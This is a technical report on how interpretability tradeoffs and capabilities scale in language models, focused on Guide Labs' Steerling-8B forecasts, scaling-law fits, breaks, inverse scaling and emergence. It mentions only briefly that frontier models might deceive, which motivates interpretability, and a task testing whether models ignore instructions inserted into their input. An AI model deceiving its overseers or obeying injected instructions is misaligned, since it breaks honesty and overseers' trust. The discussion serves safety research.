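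The team then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens with a gentler schedule and a revised independence term. Independence loss fell from 1.91 to 1.55, the value in the table. After instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer requests, it was 2.86. The compute-only forecast of 2.16 is therefore too high before instruction tuning and too low after it, although total compute hardly changes. In the small diffusion models, the final phase of training alone cut independence loss by a factor of 3 to 10, at least as much as the curve predicts from 250 times more compute.

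Another problem did not show up in the measures. If the model uses its concepts, amplifying one should bring that topic into the text. When Guide Labs tried this on a late checkpoint from the main run, roughly a third of the concepts never switched on, however strongly they were amplified. Training had not included this kind of intervention. Guide Labs added short training phases for it, and the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. No one could have forecast either the failure or the improvement from the four curves.

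### Is the cost of interpretability fixed?

The claim that interpretability has a fixed effect on capability predates these fits. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, trained pairs of models at three sizes, with and without a concept module, and called interpretability a "fixed tax" because the fitted lines were nearly parallel. Their interpretability measures differed from the later ones. Concept detection stayed flat with model size on their score but improved on the one used in the 2026 study.

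In their June 2026 summary, Madsen and colleagues repeat that the interpretable models have "the same slope and a small constant gap". Their published constants do not support this:

| Family | Exponent of loss against compute | Fitted floor (nats) | 90% interval for the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, ordinary | −0.060 | 1.857 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Autoregressive, with module | −0.070 | 1.193 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
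| Diffusion, ordinary | −0.053 | 2.658 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion, with module | −0.072 | 1.942 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

In both pairs, loss falls faster with the module than without it as compute increases, and the intervals for the two exponents do not overlap. Over a thousand-fold increase in compute, the interpretable model's loss would improve relative to the ordinary model's by about 7 per cent in the autoregressive pair and 12 per cent in the diffusion pair, or 0.2 and 0.4 nats at a loss of 3 nats. Taken at face value, the fits imply that the interpretable model's loss starts higher than the ordinary model's but eventually becomes lower.

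The floors also imply that, with unlimited compute, the interpretable models would end up 0.66 and 0.72 nats ahead of the ordinary ones. This is hard to believe, because the three parts of the module add up to the original hidden state, so an ordinary model with the same layers can make any prediction that the interpretable one can. Concept labels might help a model learn faster, but they shouldn't lower the best loss it could reach.

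Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes to the fixed concept library. The module makes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest model, whose other layers have only about 10 million, and 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. By their formula, the module takes almost twice as much compute per token as the rest of the smallest model, but only about 3 per cent as much as the rest of Steerling-8B. The module is therefore a heavy handicap for the smallest interpretable models, but less of one for larger models.

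This explanation is plausible, and it implies that the measured slope combines the ordinary benefit of scale with the fading of the handicap, which must stop once the module's share is close to zero. A curve fitted while the handicap is fading will therefore be too optimistic at larger scales. Both loss forecasts for Steerling-8B were too optimistic, which is consistent with this explanation, but the changes in recipe could also be responsible.

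Madsen and colleagues expect the module's share to fall below 1 per cent at frontier scale, assuming the library stays the same size. But they also hope to expand it to millions of concepts, and a frontier model may well need a larger library to cover the concepts it has learned. The overhead would then shrink more slowly.

### No ordinary twin at 8 billion parameters

The tax at Steerling-8B's scale is unknown, because Guide Labs did not train the same model without the module. The fitted curves can't provide a reliable estimate either, because their floor for ordinary diffusion models is probably too high. That floor is 2.658 nats, only 0.06 below Steerling-8B's measured loss, which would mean that no ordinary model of this kind, however large, could beat Steerling-8B by more than 0.06 nats. The ordinary runs stop at 10^20 operations, and the interval for their floor extends down to 1.95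 nats.

Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, trained with about 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven tests of common sense, knowledge and mathematics. The other six models average 57.8, with individual averages from 48.2 to 67.3.

LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model without a concept module, is the most similar of these to Steerling-8B. It used about twice as much compute and scores 61.8, ten points higher. About 70 per cent of that gap comes from the two mathematics tests, and Guide Labs found afterwards that the data for Steerling-8B's main run had contained too little mathematics and code. After instruction tuning, LLaDA leads by 21 points on a partly different set of tests. Madsen and colleagues write that Steerling-8B outperforms models with comparable budgets. This is true of LLaMA 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, which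 also used about twice its compute, but not of LLaDA.

Differences in data and training methods are clearly large enough to hide a moderate increase in the compute requirement, but the comparison is more useful for ruling out a huge one. If the concept module multiplied the requirement by 100 or more, as weight sparsity does by OpenAI's estimate, Steerling-8B would be very unlikely to beat two ordinary models that had used twice its compute. These scores are compatible with a factor of two or three, or with no increase at all.

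### Outside scrutiny

No other group appears to have repeated the fits. By the end of October 2026, Guide Labs had not announced on its blog a larger model, which would provide a second test, or an ordinary twin.

Some outside work has used Steerling-8B without testing the curves. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) concluded that interpretability methods could not correct language models' errors despite near-perfect internal representations. If that is right, a laboratory could accurately forecast how clearly a model represents concepts and still not know whether it could fix the model's mistakes. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares how strongly Steerling and other concept-based models respond when a group of concepts is switched on. The comparison is uneven because the experimenters acted on Steerling's early layers but on the other models' concept activations.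 It is also not fully independent, because Pietro Barbiero, one of the paper's authors, gave feedback on the Guide Labs manuscript.

A sharper objection, from *simulus shortform* on the forum LessWrong, is that training a model to match concept labels might make it look interpretable without those concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. In the module, each concept's contribution is a term in the token's score, which partly answers the objection, but the label may not describe everything the concept carries. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, a problem known as concept leakage. None of the four measures tests for leakage directly, so it could grow with scale while all four curves improve.

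Training an ordinary model of the same size on the same data would show how much capability Steerling-8B gives up for interpretability. Steerling-8B's main run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on 320 Nvidia A100 chips, and the ordinary model would need roughly the same. Training the ordinary model families at 3.09 × 10^20 operations would take far less compute and would show whether the gap between them and the interpretable models is still closing at the top of the fitted range.

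## When have capability forecasts across several orders of magnitude held up?

The forecast for Steerling-8B missed the loss by about 4 per cent after a 250-fold extrapolation. Forecasts for ordinary models have extrapolated further with smaller errors. The best-known one is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models that had each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any results from the run, and reports that it was highly accurate.

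OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta forecast Llama 3 405B's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The team fitted a line relating training compute to the log-probability that models assign to the correct answer, then an S-shaped curve relating that log-probability to accuracy. The forecast slightly underestimated the finished model's accuracy.

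Marin, an open research project, published a forecast of the final loss of the largest model in its Delphi suite, which has 25 billion parameters, before training it. The actual loss was within 0.2 per cent of the forecast, according to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of a smaller model in the suite.

| Forecast | Range of compute in the fit | Step beyond the fit | Published error |
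|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss on code | about a million-fold | at least 10,000-fold | "high accuracy", no figure |
| Llama 3 405B, ARC Challenge | 1,700-fold | 3,800-fold | slight underestimate, no figure |
| Delphi 25B, loss | 100-fold | 333-fold | 0.2% |
| Steerling-8B, loss | 31-fold | 250-fold | 4% |

The forecast of GPT-4's loss is the only one in the table that extrapolates about as far as the 13,000-fold step from Steerling-8B to GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI fitted its curve over a far wider range. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes that OpenAI's plot covers about ten orders of magnitude, so the fit covered about six and the extrapolation about four. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, data and compute, so outsiders can't recalculate the forecast. And laboratories have little reason to publish failed forecasts, so the record probably looks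 better than it is.

Forecasts published in advance avoid that last problem, and Marin has made several. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that Marin's next large model, with 129 billion parameters, came within 1 per cent of its published forecast.

Small errors in predicted loss mean much larger errors in compute. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a 1 per cent error in loss at 10^23 operations corresponds to a factor of about 1.7 in compute, and a 0.2 per cent error to a difference of about 11 per cent. If the forecasts for an interpretable model and its dense counterpart each missed by 1 per cent in opposite directions, the estimated ratio of the compute they need to reach the same loss would be off by a factor of nearly three.

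Marin's latest forecast is for a model with 535 billion parameters, based on runs 300 times smaller. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena, the organisation behind Marin, calls the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. The team changed the data mix during the run, which finished on 5 November 2026. If the model beats the forecast, that will be partly due to the changed data mix, so the result will be a weaker test of the curve than Delphi was.

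### Why benchmark scores are harder to forecast

Most of these successes are forecasts of loss. Forecasts of benchmark scores have a much more mixed record. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 tasks (39 per cent) met this standard. On the others, scores changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, rose suddenly, or fell as models improved.

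Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by the shape of each plot and gave no numerical cut-off, so another team might count a somewhat different share as predictable. A task that fails the straight-line test might also be predictable with another formula. When they compared ten tasks that two studies had in common, three showed clearly different trends between the studies. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one study's models improved steadily and the other's did not. The studies differed in model design and the number of answer choices, among other things. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in one study only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A flat readability trend among models of similar ability could have the same cause.

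*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced part of the difficulty to how multiple-choice tests are scored. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and the best wrong answer 0.08, and a larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. The probability of the right answer has doubled, but the larger model gets the question wrong. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of particular wrong answers too.

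They measured this effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks by calculating how closely the score on each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. That share fell to 40 per cent when they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the available choices, and it fell further when they converted the result to right or wrong.

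Meta forecast the log-probability of the correct answer first and accuracy second, and Marin does the same for its benchmark forecasts. Below about 10^21 operations, Marin's models score close to chance even while their probabilities improve smoothly, so Marin can't use the small runs alone to work out how probability translates into accuracy. It estimates that relationship from a pool of other models, and Meta estimated it partly from its older Llama 2 family.

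Forecasts of benchmark scores can still miss noticeably. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), the forecast accuracy on question answering was 64.7 per cent, but the trained model reached 62.0. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of formulas fits every task, and that averaging the loss over all tokens discards useful information. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a formula with two constants describes accuracy well for models of up to 17 billion parameters. That result holds for a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, so the good fit may be due as much to the constant training recipe as to the predictability of benchmarks.

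*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pretraining data and the same pretraining loss have about the same capabilities, even if their architectures differ. If this extends to interpretable designs, a forecaster could estimate the capability axis of a tradeoff curve by predicting an interpretable model's loss and using ordinary models trained on the same data to convert it into benchmark scores.

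There is no pool of larger interpretable models from which to learn how interpretability scores behave. Many of these scores also resemble accuracy more than loss. AutoInterp counts correct guesses, and the circuit sizes of Gao and colleagues at OpenAI depend on a fixed target, so either score can stay the same while the model changes gradually and then shift abruptly. Such scores would probably extrapolate about as well as benchmark results.

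### What the successful forecasts had in common

The successful loss forecasts used the same training recipe at every size, or fixed rules for adjusting it. Delphi's rules set the complete configuration from the compute budget, including a learning rate that depends on the length of the run. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, tuned even more thoroughly. For each of 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, the researchers tried several learning rates and random seeds and kept the best run. They then forecast the losses of five models with up to 113 times the compute of the largest fitted run, with a worst error of 0.66 per cent.

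Comparisons of interpretable designs mostly lack the consistent training recipe that such forecasts need. Guide Labs changed the training schedule between the models it compared, as did Mack and colleagues. Korznikov and colleagues kept one recipe, but only for models of the same depth.

A new design also starts without a track record. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, explains that Marin's two previous large runs had finished within 1 per cent of their targets without any sudden jumps in loss. Departing far from those architectures would have meant losing that evidence, so a new component needed a larger benefit to be included. Small tests can also miss problems. One of Marin's optimiser settings looked fine until the team raised the learning rate by 20 per cent, which produced growing spikes in the training signal. Anyone scaling up a new interpretable architecture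 has to find similar problems without earlier large runs as a guide.

Interpretable families also have fewer runs to forecast from. Delphi's forecast rests on 81 smaller runs, all using one recipe, and no interpretable family has nearly as many with both loss and readability measured. Guide Labs comes closest, with about 20, and is the only one to have made the final check against a much larger model. Interpretable families therefore best meet the condition of having a smooth target, and they meet it only for loss.

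Even when the conditions are met, a forecast's accuracy can depend on the formula used. *Meta Models* (2026) re-examined seven Delphi models larger than those used in the fit. Marin's forecasts missed these models' losses by 0.018 nats on average, while an ordinary Chinchilla fit to the smaller runs missed by 0.149.

### Checking a curve on five model sizes

A forecaster can test a formula before paying for a large run by fitting it to smaller existing models and predicting the largest ones. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) did this with 245 of the Chinchilla runs, fitting models of up to 4 billion parameters and predicting 24 larger ones. The average error was 1.34 per cent for a power law and 0.79 per cent for a formula with quadratic terms. In a similar test on 112 expensive runs from another collection, *Skaling* (2026) reports an error of 0.60 per cent for its own formula, about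 a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's error.

To illustrate the check, suppose a team trains an interpretable design at five sizes with 20 tokens per parameter, so doubling the size quadruples the compute. The team also trains a dense counterpart of each model on the same data. The last column compares the interpretable model's compute with the compute a dense model would need to reach the same loss, interpolated between neighbouring dense runs.

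| Parameters | Relative compute | Loss, interpretable | Loss, dense twin | Compute tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 | 3.60 | 3.20 | unknown |
| 200 million | 4 | 3.30 | 2.96 | unknown |
| 400 million | 16 | 3.06 | 2.77 | 7× |
| 800 million | 64 | 2.87 | 2.61 | 8× |
| 1.6 billion | 256 | 2.73 | 2.49 | 11× |

The gap in loss between the models and their dense twins shrinks from 0.40 to 0.24 nats, which looks encouraging, but the compute tax is growing. The tax is unknown for the two smallest models because even the smallest dense twin beats them, so the team should also train some smaller dense models.

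Next, the team holds out the 1.6-billion-parameter interpretable model, fits three formulas to the other four models, and compares the formulas' forecasts with the held-out model's measured loss of 2.73.

| Formula | Forecast at 1.6 billion | Error | Forecast at 10,000 times that compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | 2.65 | 0.08 | 1.60 |
| Power law with a floor | 2.72 | 0.01 | 2.26 |
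| Quadratic on logarithmic scales | 2.72 | 0.01 | 2.57 |

The test rules out the power law without a floor. It can't distinguish the power law with a floor from the quadratic, even though their long-range forecasts differ by 0.31 nats, because the hidden model used only four times as much compute as the next largest. Hiding the two largest models doesn't separate them either. But the quadratic is hard to trust because it bends upwards and predicts that loss will start to rise at about 300 times the compute of the largest model. That leaves the power law with a floor, but a miss of only 0.01 nats was enough to move its floor from 2.12 to 2.20 nats when the team refitted it to all five models.

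Repeating a few of the runs with new seeds would show whether 0.01 nats is more than chance. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends this, along with leaving some model sizes out of the fit and checking the errors for a trend. If a formula is too optimistic for each successive model, the slope or floor is probably changing, and the error will grow as the formula is extrapolated further.

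The team needs a larger increase in compute to tell the two surviving formulas apart. When both are refitted to all five models, their forecasts differ by about 0.08 nats for a run with 100 times the compute of the largest model. Before starting that run, the team should publish both forecasts, the training recipe, and the size of error that would count as a failure. It should do the same for the dense twin and the readability score. Otherwise it could forecast the loss correctly without learning anything about the tax or whether the larger model is any easier to read.

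## Can the curve bend, or new abilities appear, beyond the measured range?

Fitting a formula without the largest model and then predicting that model's result can reveal a formula that is slightly wrong everywhere, but not one that fits every existing model and fails at larger sizes because the relationship changes. A point where a scaling curve's slope changes is called a *break*.

### A formula with breaks

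Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows for any number of breaks:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁·f₁) · … · (1 + (x/dₙ)^(1/fₙ))^(−cₙ·fₙ)

Here y is the measured quantity, such as loss or circuit size, and x is the quantity that grows, such as compute. Without the brackets, the equation is the usual power law with a floor, and each bracket adds one break. When x is far below d, the term (x/d)^(1/f) is almost zero, so the bracket is almost 1 and has almost no effect. When x is far above d, the bracket raised to its exponent is approximately (x/d)^(−c), which adds c to the steepness of the curve.

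The last column of this table gives invented values for an example with one break.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Limit on improvement | 0 |
| b | Height of the first segment | 1,000 |
| c₀ | Steepness of the first segment | 0.3 |
| d₁ | Position of the break | 300 |
| c₁ | Change in steepness at the break (a negative value slows or reverses the improvement) | −0.6 |
| f₁ | Width of the break (smaller is sharper) | 0.2 |

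Suppose y is the average number of connections in a circuit, and a team has trained models with up to 100 times the compute of its smallest. The team can't tell whether its models follow the curve with the break or the same curve without it:

| Relative compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1,000 | 501 | 251 | 126 | 63 |
| Break at 300 | 1,000 | 501 | 251 | 259 | 517 |

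At the largest measured model, the curves differ by 0.05 per cent. If each measurement had 5 per cent random noise, the team would need to average about 10,000 runs of that model to reduce the noise to the size of this gap. Two orders of magnitude later, the curves differ by a factor of eight, and the circuits are growing instead of shrinking. A gentler break would give more warning. With f₁ = 1, the circuits at 100 times the compute would already be 19 per cent larger than the unbroken curve predicts.

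Caballero and colleagues tested the formula on a public collection of scaling curves, most of which show how performance changes with the amount of training data. They fitted each formula to results from the smaller training sets and tested its predictions for the larger ones. The formula with breaks gave the best forecast on 69 per cent of 72 image-classification tasks and 75 per cent of 20 language tasks. The power law with a floor was best on about 4 and 5 per cent, respectively.

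The benefit of allowing a break depended on what the curve measured. On one curve for ImageNet, it cut the prediction error from about 13 per cent to under 1 per cent. On five curves for the loss of language models, the formulas with and without a break both missed by less than 0.2 per cent. The extra constants sometimes made predictions worse, and on one curve for another image test, the error rose from 13 to 21 per cent. These results suggest that breaks are a bigger problem for benchmark scores, and probably for interpretability scores, than for loss.

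Fitting the formula also takes more data than is available for interpretable models. With one break it has six constants, and each further break adds three. Caballero and colleagues found that seven model sizes were often too few, because results vary more between random seeds when model size is what changes. Mack and colleagues measured their tax at two model sizes, and Guide Labs used four compute budgets.

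### Why earlier data cannot locate a sharp break

Most of the successful forecasts used data from around the break. To see what happens without such data, Caballero and colleagues trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 examples, and averaged the results over more than 1,000 seeds at each training-set size. Performance started to improve much faster at around 415 examples. The formula predicted the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples.

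They then removed the noise by generating points from the fitted formula. The forecast still failed unless the data reached 415 examples, almost exactly where the break lies. So more runs before the break would not have helped, because the bracket stays so close to 1 before a sharp break that the data contain almost no information about d, c or f. If f₁ were 0.02 in the circuit example, the two curves would differ at the largest measured model by about two parts in 10^26, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

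If the curve breaks sharply inside the measured range, the points before the break may provide no information about the slope after it. Adding more very small models to the fit can then narrow the error bars without improving the forecast.

Poor tuning can also make a curve appear to break. *Small-Scale Experiments* trained language models from 4 million to 268 million parameters with many training settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. If a team tries only a few settings per size, the curve can therefore look steep at first and flatter later, even if the best possible losses follow a straight power law.

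### Double descent

Double descent is a well-known case of a curve that changes direction. As a network grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak near the size at which the network can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. A power law with a floor moves in only one direction, so it can't follow such a curve. Caballero and colleagues were able to fit published double descent results for translation models using a curve with two breaks.

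Double descent is probably not a major risk for forecasts of pretraining loss. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, perhaps because of ordinary practices such as stopping training early. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) attributes the double descent peak in its simplified model to fitting the data without regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme weights), not to the scaling law.

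Researchers can still produce double descent. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) found the peak after two million training steps, and its position shifted with the amount of training data. One experiment used only 2,048 training examples, so the models saw each one many times. An interpretable model trained for very long on a small dataset might show the same effect.

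### Tasks where larger models did worse

In 2022, a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger language models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues report in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that it received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. They tested models trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 operations. In one winning task, the model must repeat a sentence that contains a spelling mistake. Small models usually copy the mistake, while larger ones more often correct it, apparently because they have learned more strongly what normal text looks like.

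McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes:

- The model prefers text it has memorised to the instructions in front of it.
- It imitates bad patterns in its training data, such as faulty logic.
- It solves an easier task that resembles the real one.
- The worked examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

Most of these trends changed when Google tested a larger model. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) ran the 11 tasks on PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance kept getting worse as models grew on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose again, and on one it improved throughout. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the four remaining trends U-shaped or flat.

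They suggest that medium-sized models learn the easier task and large ones learn to ignore it, but they call this speculative and did not test it. The recovery was often incomplete, leaving the largest model no better than the smallest. Performance can also improve with scale and then decline, as it did on a task that tests whether models ignore instructions inserted into their input.

These results show that a trend over five orders of magnitude can change direction for a model with five times more compute. They don't show how often this happens, because the tasks came from a contest that looked for unusual ones.

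More recent studies of standard benchmarks suggest that inverse scaling affects a small share of problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found it on 3.9 to 11.3 per cent of problems, depending on the benchmark, in models with up to 405 billion parameters. On those problems, small models averaged 66.1 per cent and large models 41.5 per cent. Some of that gap arises because the problems were selected for large models' poor performance on them.

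*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models that process both images and text, comparing every pair within a family on every type of question with enough examples. The smaller model did clearly better in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, but only 133 of those 375 pass a standard significance test, even before correcting for the thousands of comparisons. Among the affected types of question, 87 per cent had curves that changed direction instead of falling steadily. Models in the same family can also differ in their training data and image-processing parts, so size may not be the cause in every case.

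### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A curve can also be flat and then rise. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 models could add three-digit numbers only when trained with at least about 2 × 10^22 operations. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

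The most striking example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, and GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, later beat chance without a major change in architecture.

Most interpretable models are below all of these levels. The largest runs behind the Steerling-8B forecast used 3 × 10^20 operations, less than a fortieth of the smallest figure that Wei, Tay and colleagues give for an ability that appears when a model is prompted with examples. Better data and training methods can lower these levels by bringing an ability to smaller models.

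Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps usually come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If each token is right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, the score is p^5:

| Probability per token | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
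| Score, all five tokens required | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The bottom row improves steadily, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A score of 0.002 would probably show up as zero on a test with 100 questions.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. On GPT-3's arithmetic, counting wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers made the curves smooth, and a larger set of test questions showed that the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under a score based on the probabilities the models gave to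 each answer.

Scoring doesn't explain every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of text and tested them repeatedly during training. On most tasks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On MMLU, a Chinese exam test and a set of school mathematics problems in two languages, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then improved. For the two exam tests, the probability the models assigned to the correct answer also stayed flat until that point, so the threshold doesn't depend on marking answers right or wrong. The 2.2 figure applies only to their text and tokenizer.

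If such thresholds also hold for interpretable models, how the capability gap changes with scale depends on whether it is measured in loss or in benchmark points. Suppose a dense model reaches a loss of 2.15 nats and an interpretable one with the same compute reaches 2.25. They differ by only 0.1 nats, but the dense model has started to score above chance on exam questions and the interpretable one has not. With more compute, the interpretable model would cross the threshold too. The gap in benchmark points can therefore grow and then shrink while the gap in nats stays the same.

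Chance can also affect whether an ability seems to emerge suddenly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of small models on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the results fell into a high group and a low group depending on the random seed. Choosing different seeds could make improvement with size look smooth or emergent on the same task. If a team trains only one interpretable model and one dense counterpart, the difference between them on such a task may be due to chance.

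Researchers can now forecast some jumps in ability. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made a benchmark easier by helping the model with its answers, so that even small models got some of them right. They fitted one formula that predicts accuracy from compute and the amount of help, then set the help to zero to estimate accuracy without it. In the best version of their method, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced each token the tested model chose.

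The method used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict the accuracy of a 10^23-operation model on the school mathematics problems. Its prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true value, 25.9 per cent. An ordinary fit to the same models was 13 points too low, and including models trained with up to 10^22 operations only reduced the error to 12 points. But the method needs a chosen task with known solutions, so it can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test.

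### What a smooth loss curve can hide

Some abrupt changes inside a network are easy to miss in its average loss. The best-studied example is the formation of *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. If a story has mentioned "Ms Okafor", an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" after the next "Ms".

Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads form abruptly during training. The change didn't coincide with any scheduled adjustment to the training settings, and it also occurred when they trained some of the small models on different data. Predictions improved for some tokens and got worse for others, such as when a word reappeared but was followed by a different token than last time. These effects partly cancel out in the loss, which averages over all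 tokens.

The formation of induction heads is visible in a model's loss during training. But a tradeoff curve usually plots only each model's final loss, which doesn't show when the heads formed or whether a new kind of circuit appeared between one model size and the next.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why induction heads form so suddenly. They held some of the network's activations fixed during training and identified three smaller circuits that interact to produce the abrupt change. An abrupt change can still be predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that a simple equation using batch size and context length (how much text the model sees at once) predicts when the heads form, regardless of model size.

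Other abilities appear less regularly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never succeeded at continuing a repeated sequence. All the 160-million- and 410-million-parameter models did, but at different points in training. Larger models succeeded earlier on average.

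In each case, the probability of the right answer jumped when a few attention heads learned which positions to attend to. To test whether this caused the jump, the researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the model from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the ability did depend on a sudden internal change, even though the overall loss of such models falls smoothly with size.

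Average loss can bend too. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a model's loss falls quickly at first and then abruptly slows. Larger models slow down at a lower loss and improve faster afterwards. Extrapolating from the fast phase would predict far too low a loss, so an interpretable model should be compared with its dense counterpart only after both have passed the slowdown.

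### Behaviours that small models lack

The interpretability axis has a more basic problem, because a small model has no circuit for something it can't do. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured circuits for simple Python tasks such as closing quotes and counting brackets. A frontier model can do these too, but researchers want to interpret it to check for behaviours such as deception, which may depend on abilities the small models lack.

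Even among the three circuits Gao and colleagues studied by hand, readability fell quickly as the task got harder. The main parts of the quote-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues thought someone could probably work out this circuit without knowing the task in advance. The main parts of the bracket-counting circuit have 283 connections, and the parts they left out of their description add another 1,217. They doubted anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task.

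A score based on a fixed list of tasks can therefore improve while the model as a whole becomes harder to understand. Suppose a larger model's circuits for 20 old tasks shrink from 400 connections each to 200, but the model has also learned 20 new tasks whose circuits have 10,000 connections each. On the old list, the model looks twice as readable. Over all 40 tasks, the geometric mean is about 1,400 connections, more than three times the original 400.

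Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce "extremely large and complicated circuits" for complex behaviour in more capable models, even under optimistic assumptions. They also think such models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. Their experiments can't show whether this is true. A better test would add harder tasks at each model size and report their circuits separately, to show how circuit size grows with task difficulty as well as model size.

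### Bends that interpretable designs could produce

Interpretable designs have fixed parts and their own training problems, which could bend their curves even if dense models keep scaling smoothly. No published study has tested the predictions below, so they are hypotheses.

**The curve is most likely to bend because the concept module's handicap fades.** Guide Labs' loss curves are probably steeper than usual because the module takes up a smaller share of the model as the model grows. Once that share is close to zero, the curves should become less steep. Guide Labs could check this by training small models with a much smaller library, which would remove most of the handicap from the start.

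**The concept library may run out of room.** A frontier model may use far more concepts than the roughly 135,000 that Steerling-8B's library can hold, and the rest would have to go into the residual. The share of each prediction that comes from concepts would then stop rising or start to fall. One of the Guide Labs fits levels off, but the small models' results don't show why. If the library is the cause, models of the same size with smaller libraries should level off at a lower value.

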